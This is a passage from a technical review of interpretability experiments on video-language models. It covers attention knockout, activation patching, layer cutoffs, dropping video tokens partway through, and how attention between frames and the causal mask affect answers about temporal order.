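For the jacket question, the clean input could be the original clip and the corrupted input the same clip in reverse. The model answers "Wear jacket" to the original and "Take off jacket" to the reversed clip. If copying the video tokens' states at layer 10 from the original run into the reversed run restores "Wear jacket", those states already contained the direction of the movement. Geva and colleagues distinguish patching, which shows where information is located, from knockout, which shows where it moves.

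The softmax now has its full set of sources, and the model itself produces each copied state, but combining states from two runs is still artificial. The result also depends heavily on the second input. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions in text models, stresses that the changed prompt in effect defines the task, and it uses two kinds, one with a different correct symbol and one with different correct content. For video, a second clip with another person in another room would differ in far more than the direction of movement, and the patch would copy those differences too. The reversed clip keeps the people and the room the same.

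Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, used this kind of minimal pair for images. They asked whether one object was to the left or right of another, ran the model on an image and its mirror image, and swapped states between the two at one layer at a time. Swapping the image tokens changed the answer in early layers but not later. Swapping the text tokens had a growing effect towards the later layers, and swapping only the word for the object mattered in a narrow band in the middle. They measured the result as

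$$\text{belief shift}=\frac{P_{\text{original}}-P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{original}}-P_{\text{mirrored}}}$$

where each $P$ is the probability of the answer that is right for the original image. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that the model answered as if it had seen the mirror image.

As a control, Kang and colleagues changed the colours instead of mirroring the image. The measure then varied between about −20 and 20, which they describe as mostly noise. This is partly because a change of colour hardly affects an answer about left and right, so the denominator is close to zero. If the two probabilities are 0.80 and 0.79, they differ by only 0.01, and a random shift of 0.10 produces a value of 10. Using the plain difference in probability would have made the control clearer.

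*What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) applies patching directly to video models. It records the video tokens' states in a run with the frames in order, then inserts them into a run with the frames shuffled. Each frame receives its own states from the ordered run, so if the shuffled clip shows the original fifth frame first, the tokens in first place receive the fifth frame's states. The patch leaves the text tokens and position codes unchanged. If it restores the model's behaviour, the video tokens' states from the ordered run must have held what the shuffled run lacked, even though the tokens are still in the wrong places.

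Newer models also complicate this experiment. In Qwen3-VL, features from the vision encoder enter the language model again inside its first three layers, so if only the first layer's input is patched, the shuffled frames' features return in the next two. The study therefore includes a version that patches all three layers, and other versions patch anywhere from one layer to every layer.

Patching takes more runs than knockout if the aim is to find single tokens. Every position in every layer needs its own run, which comes to 36,864 runs per question for 1,152 video tokens and 32 layers. A sliding-window knockout of one connection takes 32 runs. Patching whole groups at once takes a similar number, but the results are as coarse as those from knockout.

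The result of patching can depend on which tokens are patched. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies what image models do when a picture contradicts what they have learned, as with a blue strawberry. It patches only the last token, which earlier work had identified as the most informative position. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) studies a similar conflict in nine models. It reports that patching the last token left 90 to 98 percent of answers unchanged, while patching the whole sequence gave very different results. Patching all the text tokens changed at most 2 percent of answers.

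That last figure seems to contradict Kang and colleagues, who found strong effects from text tokens. Besides the different tasks, the choice of layer may explain much of the difference. *Arbitration Failure* patches at a layer chosen by a separate analysis, and if the text tokens don't yet contain the relevant visual information at that layer, copying their states can't transfer it. Patching the last token has the opposite problem in late layers, because a patch at the very end of the network copies the finished answer and always succeeds, wherever in the video the evidence came from.

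Neither method can make up for a poor choice of components. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) blocks the entire output of an attention or feed-forward layer, and finds that early attention layers contribute more to factual recall than feed-forward layers in text models of the Qwen family. Geva and colleagues had earlier cancelled such outputs in GPT-2 and found the reverse. Unlike LLaVA-NeXT-7B-Video-FT, VideoLLaMA3-7B contains a Qwen language model, so the two may rely on attention and feed-forward layers to different degrees even before they process any video.

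## Locating the layers where video evidence reaches the text

Using attention knockout, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (CVPR 2025) found that visual information in image models reaches the answer through the question. The video studies built on this result.

The researchers tested four models of the LLaVA family: the 7b and 13b versions of LLaVA-1.5, and two later models that take in images at higher resolution, LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7b and Llama3-LLaVA-NEXT-8b. The questions came from GQA, a set of questions about photographs such as "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?" The researchers chose about 5,500 questions from six types on which the models averaged more than 80 percent accuracy, and analyzed only those each model answered correctly, so the results describe fairly easy questions.

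Most of the published curves are for LLaVA-1.5-13b, which has 40 layers. With a nine-layer window, blocking each connection had these effects:

- **Image to question:** the probability of the answer fell by about 60 percent on average near layers 0 to 4. There was a second drop around layer 10, which averaged about 21 percent in four of the six question types and was smaller in the other two.
- **Question to last token:** the probability fell by up to about 30 percent, mainly in the middle layers.
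- **Image to last token:** almost nothing changed, apart from a slight drop on open questions such as "In which part of the image is the dog?"
- **Last token to itself:** almost nothing changed.

The flat curve for image to last token is weak evidence by itself, because a last token that can't attend to the image may get the same information from the question. But when the researchers stopped the question tokens from attending to the image, the probability fell by 60 percent, even though the last token could still attend to the image directly. The direct route evidently can't replace the one through the question.

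### The same order in video, at different layers

Kim and colleagues found the same order in LLaVA-NeXT-7B-Video-FT. Information passes from the video to the question tokens in the early-to-middle layers, then from the question tokens to the last token in the middle-to-late layers. Little information passes directly from the video to the last token.

In the jacket task, blocking the question's access to the video lowered the probability of the answer by 3.9 percent in layers 1–5, 15.1 percent in layers 6–10 and 21.5 percent in layers 11–15. The drop was still above the study's 5 percent threshold in layers 16–20, then fell to 0.2 percent in layers 21–25 and zero in layers 26–30. Blocking the connection from the question to the last token caused a drop above the threshold only in layers 16–25, so the two stages overlap by about five layers.

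Even the largest of these drops would not change a fairly confident answer. No single stretch of nine layers is essential for a typical question of this kind, presumably because much of the same information can reach the text through the layers that remain open.

Blocking the image in the first few layers did by far the most damage in LLaVA-1.5-13b, but blocking the frames in the early layers of the video model did very little. This may be because the question tokens gain little from the frames until the frames have exchanged information, which happens mostly in layers 6–15 of the video model. However, the models and questions also differ between the two studies. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues report that even the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7b draws less on the background of the image in its first layers than the 13b version does. Running the image questions through the video model would show whether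 the type of input or the training accounts for the difference.

Kim and colleagues also traced wrong answers on the jacket task and the task about moving objects, and found that information flowed from video to question to last token in much the same way as for correct answers. This route carries misleading evidence as readily as good evidence, so finding it intact doesn't show that the answer is correct.

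The order in which information flows depends on the prompt format. On the open-ended versions of the questions, the last token took in video information directly in the middle layers, although some still came through the question. The finding that little information passes directly from the video to the last token therefore applies to multiple-choice prompts.

### How late the text still needs the video

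A sliding window leaves all later layers open, so a flat curve at layer 22 could mean that layers 27 to 32 do the same job. Gou and colleagues avoided this problem with their cutoff schedule, which blocks attention from the text to the video in every layer after a chosen one. They moved the cutoff two layers at a time and tested LongVA, InternVideo2.5, LLaVA-OneVision and LLaVA-Video, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 32 frames per video.

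Accuracy rose gradually as more layers were opened, with the largest gain when access grew from 50 to 60 percent of the depth. Opening the remaining layers added little or nothing. The pattern held on MVBench, EgoSchema and Video-MME, and a similar one was reported for a 32-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-Video.

The sixty percent figure is approximate. In a 28-layer model such as LongVA, the nearest cutoffs are layers 13, 15 and 17, or 46, 54 and 61 percent of the depth. The jump depends on whether text tokens can attend to video tokens somewhere in layers 14 to 17. Testing every layer in that region would locate the jump more precisely and take little extra compute.

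The jump may also depend on information that reached the text in earlier layers. By then the text tokens have had access to the video for more than a dozen layers, and what they get from it in layer 16 may be useful only because of what they got before. One could test this by letting the text attend to the video only in layers 14 to 17. If accuracy stayed near the level without any video, the earlier access would be necessary too.

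### A few layers that do outsized harm

Gou and colleagues then blocked four layers at a time. Blocking most windows changed accuracy very little, but blocking a few reduced it substantially, and they give layers 12–16 as an example. They plot each window at its last layer, so a drop at positions 12 to 16 comes from blocking layers somewhere between 9 and 16. For the two LLaVA models, they also name layer 8 as an outlier, even though they count the first eight layers as non-critical when they discuss saving computation. Perhaps they mean that the harm begins at layer 8, but the two descriptions don't fit together well.

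The damage occurred even though the text tokens could still attend to the video from layer 17 onwards. Attention in these later layers didn't make up for the attention blocked in layers 9 to 16, so information from the video has to reach the text by a certain depth.

One possible explanation is that the last token in LLaVA-NeXT-7B-Video-FT collects information from the question mostly in layers 16–25, so anything that reaches the question tokens much later can't usefully contribute to the answer. Another is that the heads in later layers never learned to read video tokens, since the text tokens normally have the information they need by then. A patching experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could block the video up to layer 16, then insert the question tokens' layer-16 states from a normal run. If the answer recovered, the route from the question tokens to the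 answer would still be working. Inserting the same states at progressively later layers would show the layer at which this route stops working.

The outliers call for some caution because accuracy is a coarse score. Gou and colleagues test four models on three test sets with three kinds of blocking and more than twenty window positions, so some large drops will occur by chance, especially on EgoSchema's 500 questions. An outlier is much more credible if it appears at the same layers on all three test sets than on just one.

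### Comparing the two results at equal depth

Layer numbers from models with different depths aren't directly comparable, so the table converts them into shares of the total.

| Finding | Model depth | Layers | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second drop for image to question (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues) | 40 | around 10 | about 25% |
| Largest drop for video to question (Kim and colleagues) | 32 | 11–15 | 34–47% |
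| Outlier layers (Gou and colleagues) | 28 | 12–16 | 43–57% |
| End of the range for video to question (Kim and colleagues) | 32 | 20 | 62.5% |
| Last large gain from more access (Gou and colleagues) | 28 | about 17 | about 60% |

The two video ranges end at similar points, 62.5 and about 60 percent, even though the two studies used different models, questions and measures and disagree about attention between frames.

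I think the agreement is less surprising than it seems, because both studies look for the point where an effect disappears, and that point doesn't depend much on how they measure the effect.

In layers where the text no longer depends on the video, blocking the connection between them changes neither the probability nor the accuracy on any question. Lucky guesses and questions that can be answered without the video make the drops in earlier layers smaller, but they don't change the layer at which the drops end. The dispute over attention between frames, however, is about the size of an effect, which depends heavily on the choice of questions and measure.

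All the models also share the same basic design, and several come from the LLaVA family. Two results from them are therefore weaker evidence than two from unrelated designs.

The match may also be partly due to rounding. Kim and colleagues appear to have averaged the drops in probability from their nine-layer windows over five neighbouring centres. If so, the −0.2 percent for layers 21–25 includes the window that blocks layers 17 to 25. That window lowered the probability by at most 1 percent, unless some of the five windows raised it. The text in this model may therefore take in little more from the video after layer 16, or 50 percent of the depth, and the range would extend to layer 20 partly because of the window's width.

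Relative depth may not be the right scale either. In the other models that Kim and colleagues tested, which have 28 to 40 layers, the range also ends at layer 20, or 50 to 71 percent of the depth. Groups of five layers are too coarse to show whether the cutoff depends on relative depth or layer number. For a new model, measuring the cutoff is safer than estimating it by multiplying the number of layers by 0.6.

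Patching experiments on still images by Kang and colleagues (2026) also support some kind of cutoff, since swapping the image tokens changed the answer only when done in early layers. Their method doesn't change the attention mask, so an unfamiliar mask can't explain why late visual tokens appear unimportant.

### Whether early layers perceive and later layers reason

Gou and colleagues describe a two-stage process in which lower layers do "perceptual encoding" and higher layers do "abstract reasoning". The cutoff test supports only part of this description. It shows at which layer the text stops needing the video, but not what the later layers compute, because the researchers changed only those layers' access to the video.

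The same curve fits several explanations of what the later layers do. They might compare the options and reason about them, or they might only carry a finished result from the question tokens to the last token or turn it into the form the prompt asks for, such as a letter. In the jacket example, the model may have worked out by layer 16 that the sleeve is going on, not coming off, and used the remaining layers only to produce "Wear".

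There is some evidence against a clean division between perception and reasoning. Gou and colleagues sorted the Video-MME questions into perception, recognition, reasoning and other tasks, and found a similar curve for each group. A question about the colour of an object needs hardly any reasoning, yet the perception group also gained from access to the video up to about the same depth. The cutoff seems to mark where the transfer from video to text ends, whatever the kind of question. If frames exchange information about a movement in layers 6–15, as Kim and colleagues found, some of what most people would call reasoning about time happens well before the cutoff.

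A more direct test would block attention between text tokens after layer 18 and compare the effect on simple perceptual questions and on questions that need several steps, with the two sets matched for the model's normal accuracy. If the later layers do the reasoning, accuracy should fall more on the multi-step questions. An equal drop would make it more likely that those layers are passing on or formatting an answer. Because the block also cuts off the last token, the test would need a version that leaves that token's connections open.

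### Dropping the video tokens partway through

If the text tokens take no useful information from the video tokens after a certain layer, the later layers can process the text alone. Gou and colleagues removed the video tokens after layer 18 without retraining. In LLaVA-OneVision, the remaining layers then process about 100 tokens instead of more than 6,000.

The saving is easy to calculate. With $N$ frames of $M$ tokens and $P$ text tokens, the attention computation in one layer is roughly proportional to $(NM+P)^2$, and after the exit it is proportional to $P^2$. If the tokens leave after layer $e$ of $L$, the share of attention computation that remains is

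$$\frac{e}{L}+\left(1-\frac{e}{L}\right)\left(\frac{P}{NM+P}\right)^2$$

For LLaVA-OneVision, $e/L$ is 18/28 and the second term is close to zero, which gives 64.3 percent. InternVideo2.5 uses only 672 video tokens, so text makes up more of its sequence. Its published figure of 57.0 percent matches an exit after layer 18 of 32.

The results for all four models, with those for LongVA and InternVideo2.5 from the 2026 supplement by Gou and colleagues, are as follows:

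| Model | Attention computation left | Video-MME | MVBench | EgoSchema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video | 64.3% | 62.4 → 62.0 | 61.1 → 61.1 | 58.4 → 58.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 64.3% | 59.1 → 58.2 | 58.3 → 57.3 | 65.2 → 64.4 |
| LongVA | 64.3% | 52.9 → 52.8 | 51.5 → 50.8 | 46.2 → 46.2 |
| InternVideo2.5 | 57.0% | 59.6 → 59.4 | 73.0 → 72.4 | 68.4 → 68.6 |

In the three models that keep 64.3 percent, the exit lowers scores by 0 to 1.0 points. InternVideo2.5 loses up to 0.6 points but gains 0.2 points on EgoSchema, a difference of one question.

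The scores in the table aren't independent evidence for the cutoff, because they amount to the cutoff test at one depth, reported with exact numbers. Deleting the video tokens after layer 18 has the same effect as blocking the text from attending to them in every later layer, since video tokens can affect the answer only through text tokens that attend to them.

The late layers do seem to contribute something in LLaVA-OneVision, which loses 0.8 to 1.0 points on all three test sets. On MVBench, a loss of 1.0 points is 40 questions out of 4,000. If the exit had switched 200 answers between right and wrong at random, the net change would typically be about 14 questions, so a loss of 40, though small, would be hard to attribute to chance. The number of answers that changed in each direction would settle this, and any repeat of the test should record it.

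Gou and colleagues also found tasks on which an early exit beat the full model. LongVA improved on temporal perception, temporal reasoning and counting, and InternVideo2.5 on temporal reasoning, object recognition and counting. These gains could be due to chance, so they are weak evidence that late access to the video distracts the models. Video-MME splits its 2,700 questions among twelve tasks, an average of 225 per task, so the standard error of a score near 55 percent is about 3.3 points. With four models, twelve tasks and many possible cutoffs, a few gains are to be expected even if the exit never helps.

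The 64.3 percent estimate covers only attention. It leaves out the feed-forward parts and the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, whose compute grows in proportion to the number of positions. That compute also falls after the exit, to about 65 percent for LLaVA-OneVision by the same reasoning, but the vision encoder uses as much as before. The actual speedup depends on the hardware and has to be measured.

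All of these tests use questions with short answers. A model that writes a long description may need to consult the video again for each new detail. It could still do so in the first 18 layers if it keeps the video tokens' keys and values there, but multiple-choice scores can't show whether that is enough.

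## Testing how far the answer depends on exchange between frames

Most of a model's attention computation goes into attention between frames until the model drops its video tokens. Researchers disagree about whether the answer depends on this attention. Kim and colleagues blocked it in the first half of their model's layers, and accuracy fell by 18 to 61 points, depending on the task. Gou and colleagues blocked it in every layer of four other models and report a minimal loss.

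In both studies, the text tokens could still attend to every frame. For the jacket question, the word "Wear" could therefore take in information from both the frame with bare arms and the frame with the jacket half on.

### Large losses on questions about change

Kim and colleagues tested LLaVA-NeXT-7B-Video-FT on TVBench questions that it normally answers correctly, blocking exchange between frames first in layers 1–16 and then in layers 17–32. Random guessing would lower accuracy on these questions by 50 percentage points for tasks with two options and 75 for tasks with four.

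| Task | Options | Loss from blocking layers 1–16 | Share of the loss expected from guessing | Loss from blocking layers 17–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite actions | 2 | 24.1 | 48% | 0.5 |
| Action sequence | 2 | 20.2 | 40% | 0.7 |
| Scene change | 2 | 18.0 | 36% | 0.8 |
| Moving direction | 4 | 44.8 | 60% | 1.7 |
| Object count | 4 | 60.8 | 81% | 1.2 |

The number of options explains only part of the spread. The smallest loss is for scene changes, where any single frame shows a bedroom or a street and only the order of the scenes is missing. The largest is for counting, where a typical question is how many metal objects are moving when the video begins. A still frame can't show which objects are moving, because movement appears only as a change in position between frames.

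Both blocks remove the same number of connections, so the number removed can't explain the losses in the first half.

After the block, some of the model's replies reversed direction. The model had described a person as standing up and a sphere as moving right, but now described the person as sitting down on a chair and the sphere as moving left. It still recognised the sphere and the kind of action, as one would expect if it kept each frame's content but lost the comparison between frames. The study gives only one example per task, so it doesn't show how often these reversals happened.

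The three models that Kim and colleagues trained on video responded similarly on the jacket task. Blocking exchange between frames in nine layers at a time lowered the probability of the answer by about 11 percent in layers 6–10 and by 6 to 12 percent in layers 11–15. In VideoLLaMA3-7B, which they used as released, the probability fell by 65.1 percent in layers 1–5 and by 61.4 percent in layers 6–10.

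Part of that much larger effect may not come from preventing the model from comparing frames. Geva and colleagues found that blocking attention to the first position often lowers the probability of the answer, whatever word is there. If some tokens in the first frame have a similar role in VideoLLaMA3-7B, blocking all later frames from attending to them would disturb the model on any question. Letting later frames attend to the first frame, but not to each other, would test this.

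### Whether video training creates the dependence

The same kind of block had little effect on most tasks in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the image-trained parent model. Kim and colleagues found the same contrast for the 13-billion-parameter version and Mini-InternVL-4B. They conclude that video training creates the dependence on exchange between frames.

The training used 874,000 samples and changed the projector and the language model but not the vision encoder, so the encoder can't be the source of the difference.

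A weakness of this comparison is that each model's curve covers only the questions that model answers correctly. An image model may do little better than chance on TVBench, in which case most of its correct answers are lucky guesses. Lucky guesses don't depend on attention between frames, so blocking it couldn't cause much of a drop. The flat curve would then show only that the image model couldn't answer such questions even without blocking.

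It also doesn't show what the training changed. The tokens of later frames may have begun to carry information about movement, or they may already have carried some of it, and training led the model to use it when processing the text tokens. Researchers could train a simple classifier to predict the direction of movement from the last frame's tokens in both models. If it worked equally well in both, the second explanation would be more likely.

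### Small losses on broad benchmarks

Gou and colleagues report minimal degradation on Video-MME, MVBench and EgoSchema when they block attention between frames in every layer, and also when they block attention within frames. Performance dropped sharply only when they blocked text tokens from attending to the video. They conclude that the models combine information across space and time mainly through this attention from text to video.

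Comparing the sizes of these drops can't establish that conclusion. The answer forms at a text token, so any information it uses from the video has to reach the text. Blocking the text's access to the video removes both what each frame shows and any information that later frames' tokens had received from earlier ones. This would cause the largest drop even in a model where all comparison between frames happened in the frames' own tokens.

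The stronger evidence is that blocking attention between frames lowers accuracy only slightly. Without any exchange between frames in the language model, these models can still answer most of the questions they normally get right. They may still use such exchange when it is available.

The small loss from blocking attention within frames is less surprising, because the vision encoder has already related the patches within each frame to each other. An encoder that processes frames separately can't relate patches across frames.

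If the text tokens do gather the evidence frame by frame, they have to attend to the right frames. Kim and colleagues give an example in which the question word "begins" attends to a blue sphere at the start of the clip, and "ends" attends to objects at the end. When they blocked attention between frames, both words attended mainly to the video tokens nearest to the question. In this example, which frames the words attended to depended on exchange between frames. The study shows a few more such cases but doesn't report how often the effect occurs, so it's unclear how general it is.

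### Removing the exchange from the first layers

Gou and colleagues also used their result to reduce computation. In the two LLaVA models, they let video tokens attend only within their own frame in the first 8 layers and removed all video tokens after layer 18. This left 37.1 percent of the attention computation. In LongVA they restricted only the first 4 layers, and the published reduction for InternVideo2.5 also matches a restriction of 4 layers.

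Most of the saving comes from attention between frames because it makes up such a large part of each layer. With $N$ frames of $M$ tokens and $P$ text tokens, its share is

$$s=\frac{N(N-1)M^2}{(NM+P)^2}$$

For LLaVA-OneVision, with 32 frames of 196 tokens and about 100 text tokens, $s$ is 94 percent. Removing that share from 8 of 28 layers saves about 27 percent of the total. The early exit alone leaves 64.3 percent, so the two together should leave about 37.5 percent, close to the published figure.

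Comparing the scores with those for the early exit alone shows the effect of the restriction most clearly. The table combines the main results with those in the 2026 supplement by Gou and colleagues.

| Model | Layers restricted | Attention computation left | Video-MME | MVBench | EgoSchema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video | 1–8 | 37.1% | 62.0 → 60.0 | 61.1 → 60.8 | 58.0 → 58.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 1–8 | 37.1% | 58.2 → 58.0 | 57.3 → 57.6 | 64.4 → 65.2 |
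| LongVA | 1–4 | 51.0% | 52.8 → 53.0 | 50.8 → 51.5 | 46.2 → 46.6 |
| InternVideo2.5 | 1–4 | 47.8% | 59.4 → 58.6 | 72.4 → 72.1 | 68.6 → 67.6 |

Six scores fell and six rose. The largest change was LLaVA-Video's 2.0-point drop on Video-MME, or 54 of 2,700 questions, which is probably too many to be chance.

These results are compatible with the losses on TVBench because the two involve different layers. Kim and colleagues found that exchange between frames matters mostly in layers 6–15 of 32, which corresponds to about layers 5–13 in a model with 28. Restricting layers 1–4 misses that range, and restricting layers 1–8 leaves more than half of it unrestricted. The exception is VideoLLaMA3-7B, which had its largest drop in the first five layers. The results do conflict with the test in which Gou and colleagues blocked the exchange in every layer.

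### Which questions need the exchange

The most obvious explanation is the choice of questions. TVBench consists of questions about change, while many questions in the three broad benchmarks can be answered from a single frame.

Kim and colleagues have some direct evidence for this from Video-MME, one of the benchmarks on which the other study found little loss. The same model depended on exchange between frames much more for questions about actions than for questions about spatial layout, so the difference must come from the questions. The effect also varied much more among the spatial questions, and Kim and colleagues suggest this is because some of them happen to benefit from information about time while many don't.

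*From Vision to Language* (2026) makes a similar distinction between questions about causes and questions about temporal relations. Two models did worse on the temporal items, where they scored below chance overall. One hypothesis in the paper is that a model can often answer a causal item with evidence from one moment, whereas a temporal item requires keeping track of a sequence. Wording also affects the scores. Without the video, both models strongly preferred captions containing "before" to those containing "after", so low scores on temporal items don't measure only how well a model follows order.

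An average can hide a large effect on a few tasks. Each of MVBench's 20 tasks supplies 5 percent of its questions, so a 20-point loss on one task lowers the total by only 1 point. Scores for each task with attention between frames blocked would show whether this happened. MVBench's tasks on opposite actions and counting would be the first to check, since they resemble two TVBench tasks.

*Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* sorts the questions more systematically, using an automated procedure to separate those a language model can answer without the video, those that remain answerable when the frames are shuffled, and those that require the correct order. If the block lowered accuracy only on the last group, the choice of questions would explain most of the dispute. A loss on questions that survive shuffling would suggest that the model also needs exchange between frames for tasks that don't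 depend on order. To count the people in a clip, for example, a model needs to recognise that the same person appears in frames 2 and 5, but the order of the frames doesn't matter.

### How much the correct-only subset adds

The two studies also score their tests differently. If $a$ is the model's normal accuracy, $f$ the share of correct answers that the block turns wrong, and $g$ the share of wrong answers that it turns right, then accuracy on the full test set falls by

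$$a f-(1-a)\,g$$

On the correct-only subset, accuracy falls by $f$. Suppose a model normally answers 60 percent of the jacket questions correctly, and the block changes 24.1 percent of its right answers and 24.1 percent of its wrong ones. With two options, every changed wrong answer becomes right. Accuracy on the full set then falls by $0.6\times 24.1-0.4\times 24.1$, or only 4.8 points.

The effect on the counting task shrinks less on the full set because the task has four options. If the block changes 60.8 percent of all answers and a changed wrong answer becomes right a third of the time, a model with a normal accuracy of 50 percent loses about 20 points. The correct-only subset makes the effect look about three times as large, but a 20-point loss is still substantial.

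These examples assume that the block changes wrong answers as often as correct ones. Kim and colleagues looked at jacket questions that their model got wrong. In some cases, blocking attention between frames made the wrong answer less probable, so the exchange had contributed to the error. In others, it made the wrong answer more probable, perhaps because the model relied on static features of the scene. Some wrong answers might therefore become correct under the block, but probably not as many as in the example.

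Running the full TVBench set with layers 1–16 blocked would give a measurement in place of these guesses. This could matter because, in the half-blocked MVBench example, losing 4.8 points on opposite actions and 20 on counting would lower the average across 20 tasks by only 1.2 points if the other 18 were unchanged, and many readers would call that drop minimal.

### Differences in frames and training

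The number of frames alone is a less convincing explanation. The block cuts a frame off from an average of 3.5 earlier frames when there are 8 frames, and 15.5 when there are 32. If disturbance from the block were the main cause of the losses, the losses should be larger with 32 frames.

The time between frames may matter more. In a ten-second clip, 8 evenly spaced frames are 1.25 seconds apart, so a person putting on a jacket appears in several of them. In a one-hour video from Video-MME, 32 frames are almost two minutes apart. An arm movement is too short to span two of these frames, so exchange between them can't recover it. Kim and colleagues' check on longer videos fits this explanation, since the drops were smaller than for short clips, whether 8 or 24 frames were used.

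Training could also contribute. LongVA had no video training, so if video training creates the dependence, we would expect LongVA to show a small loss. But LLaVA-Video did have video training, so a lack of it can't explain the result for all four models.

The training data for LLaVA-NeXT-7B-Video-FT included CLEVRER, a set of synthetic videos of colliding objects. The two TVBench tasks with the largest losses also use scenes with moving cubes and spheres. A model trained on such scenes may have learned to track objects across frames in a way that other video models don't. That wouldn't explain the smaller but substantial losses on the tasks with people and changing scenes.

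Testing the models on each other's questions would separate these explanations. If LLaVA-Video's accuracy also fell sharply on TVBench with 8 frames, the questions or the number of frames would be responsible, and repeating the test with 32 frames would show which. If its accuracy fell only slightly, training would be the more likely cause.

### What reversing a video can show

Researchers can also test how much a model uses frame order by rearranging the frames, without blocking any attention. In *CircuitProbe*, Zhang and colleagues reversed the frames, swapped them locally and shuffled the whole clip. With the frames reversed, their three models averaged 54.4, 53.6 and 79.4 percent accuracy on questions they had answered correctly with the original video. They interpret the results as "bag-of-frames-like" processing, in which a model uses what the frames show but makes little use of their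 order.

A model that ignored order completely would still score 100 percent on the reversed clip, because it contains the same frames. Losses of 21 to 46 points suggest that the models don't ignore order completely, but how to interpret the losses depends on whether reversal changes the correct answer.

Reversing a clip changes the correct answer to questions about which of two events came first, but not to questions about which object a person touched. A model that followed the order perfectly would answer the order questions correctly for the reversed clip, but would be marked wrong if scored against the original answers. If half of the questions were about the order of events, such a model would score 50 percent, close to the results for two of the three models.

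A model could also score the same 50 percent if it failed to interpret the reversed video and guessed between "yes" and "no". To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to score the two groups of questions separately, against the correct answers for the reversed clip. A model that follows the broad course of events should lose less accuracy when nearby frames are swapped than when the whole clip is shuffled. A model that ignores order should lose no accuracy in either test.

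Cores and colleagues' reversal of the opposite-actions clips is easier to interpret, since it always changes the correct answer.

### How the causal mask makes order matter

A model has two sources of information about frame order besides the content of the frames. One is the position code, a numerical signal applied to queries and keys that marks each token's position. The other is the causal mask, which lets later frames attend to earlier ones but not the reverse.

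Shi, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Causality Matters*, tested the two separately in Qwen2.5-VL-7B using TempCompass, a benchmark with questions about actions, speed, direction, attribute changes and the order of events. They measured the change in the probability of the correct answer, in percentage points, so they did not need to restrict the test to questions the model got right.

One test left the frames in order but reversed their position codes. The other reversed the frames but kept each frame's original code. Reversing the codes lowered the probability by only 1.1 to 1.8 points across the four question formats. Reversing the frames lowered it by 15.5 points on multiple-choice questions, the largest drop among the four formats. This suggests that the model relies little on the position codes.

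Position codes do matter for text. When Shi and colleagues shuffled the codes of the question tokens in the first layer, the probability fell by 53.1 points on multiple-choice questions. Shuffling the codes of the video tokens in the same layer changed it by less than 0.1 points.

The second test reverses the frames but keeps each frame's position code. Text tokens come after the whole video, so they can attend to every frame in either order. Within the language model, the reversal therefore changes only which frames can attend to which, and any effect that arises there must pass through attention between frames. The test also avoids the usual problem with blocking attention, because it forces no attention weights to zero beyond those the mask always removes.

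Qwen2.5-VL merges the eight frames into four before they reach the language model. If Shi and colleagues reversed the frames before this step, they also changed the order within each merged pair, which could account for part of the 15.5 points. They also studied LLaVA-OneVision, which doesn't merge frames this way. Gou and colleagues studied it too, so it is the best model for comparing the two results.

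Shi and colleagues also blocked attention between frames in windows of five layers. The probability fell by 4 to 6 points, with the largest effect near layer 10. Blocking the question's access to the frames had its largest effect later, around layer 15. Kim and colleagues found the same order. Blocking attention between frames in layers 20–28 changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points on TempCompass and on NExT-QA, a set of questions about causes and order in everyday videos.

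### Where the exchanged information collects

Because of the mask, only the last frame can receive information from all the others. Shi and colleagues let the question attend to only one of the four merged frames at a time. With only the first frame, the probability of the correct answer fell by more than 8 points on multiple-choice questions, but with only the last, it typically fell by less than 2.

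The last frame might simply show more of what matters, such as a jacket fully on. To check this, the researchers reversed clips in yes/no questions where reversal changes the correct answer. Attending only to the last frame of the reversed clip caused the largest drop in the answer's probability, while attending only to the first frame raised it. This makes sense if they kept measuring the probability of the original clip's answer. The last frame would then have collected evidence for the reversed event, which counts against that answer.

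When Shi and colleagues blocked the question from attending to any frame but the last in layers 10–20, accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.9 points on the TempCompass formats and by 3.2 points on NExT-QA. Some information evidently still reaches the text directly from the earlier frames, so both accounts are partly right for this model.

Much of the exchange also seems to be unnecessary. In another test, the question could attend only to the last frame, and each video token only to the same area and its surroundings in earlier frames. This lowered the probability by less than 1 point. Letting each frame attend to all of the frame just before it, but no others, lowered it more, although the last frame had about 300 earlier tokens available in both cases. A few connections that reached far back were more useful than many connections to the neighbouring frame. Attention between frames can therefore be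 necessary for an answer even if most of its computation is not.

### Testing whether the text can compare the frames itself

*What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* separates two issues that a temporal score usually mixes. One is whether a question requires several frames in order. The other is whether the model recovers that order from the pixels or from the position codes. The distinction is useful here because blocking attention between frames removes the causal mask as a source of information about order but leaves the pixels and the position codes.

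Blocking attention between frames in every layer allows a direct test of the claim that text tokens combine the evidence themselves, because a frame's tokens then don't depend on the frames before it. If the model's encoder also handles each frame separately, researchers can reverse the clip but let each frame keep its original position code, and the text tokens will have exactly the same keys and values to attend to. The model must then give the same answer to both versions.

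With the same block in place, they could instead leave the frames where they are and reverse only the position codes. If the model compares the frames at the text tokens and uses the codes to order them, its answer to the jacket question should change from "Wear jacket" to "Take off jacket". If the answer stays the same, the model is probably relying on a single frame, on clues to order within the frames, or on the wording of the options. Running this test on LLaVA-OneVision would show whether the losses that Gou and colleagues found were small because the model has a second way to follow order or because the questions don't require it to follow order.

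## Tracing the answer through the option tokens

In a multiple-choice prompt, the question tokens include the answer options, so information from the video could reach the last token through the question itself, the options, or both. Kim and colleagues expected words about time, such as "begins" or "first", to matter most. These words differ from question to question, which makes them hard to compare, so the researchers used the options as a stand-in.

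### Blocking each part of the question from the last token

Kim and colleagues divided the question tokens into three groups. If the clip shows someone putting on a jacket, the groups are:

- the non-option question, "What is the action being performed in the video?"
- the true option, "(A) Wear jacket"
- the false option, "(B) Take off jacket"

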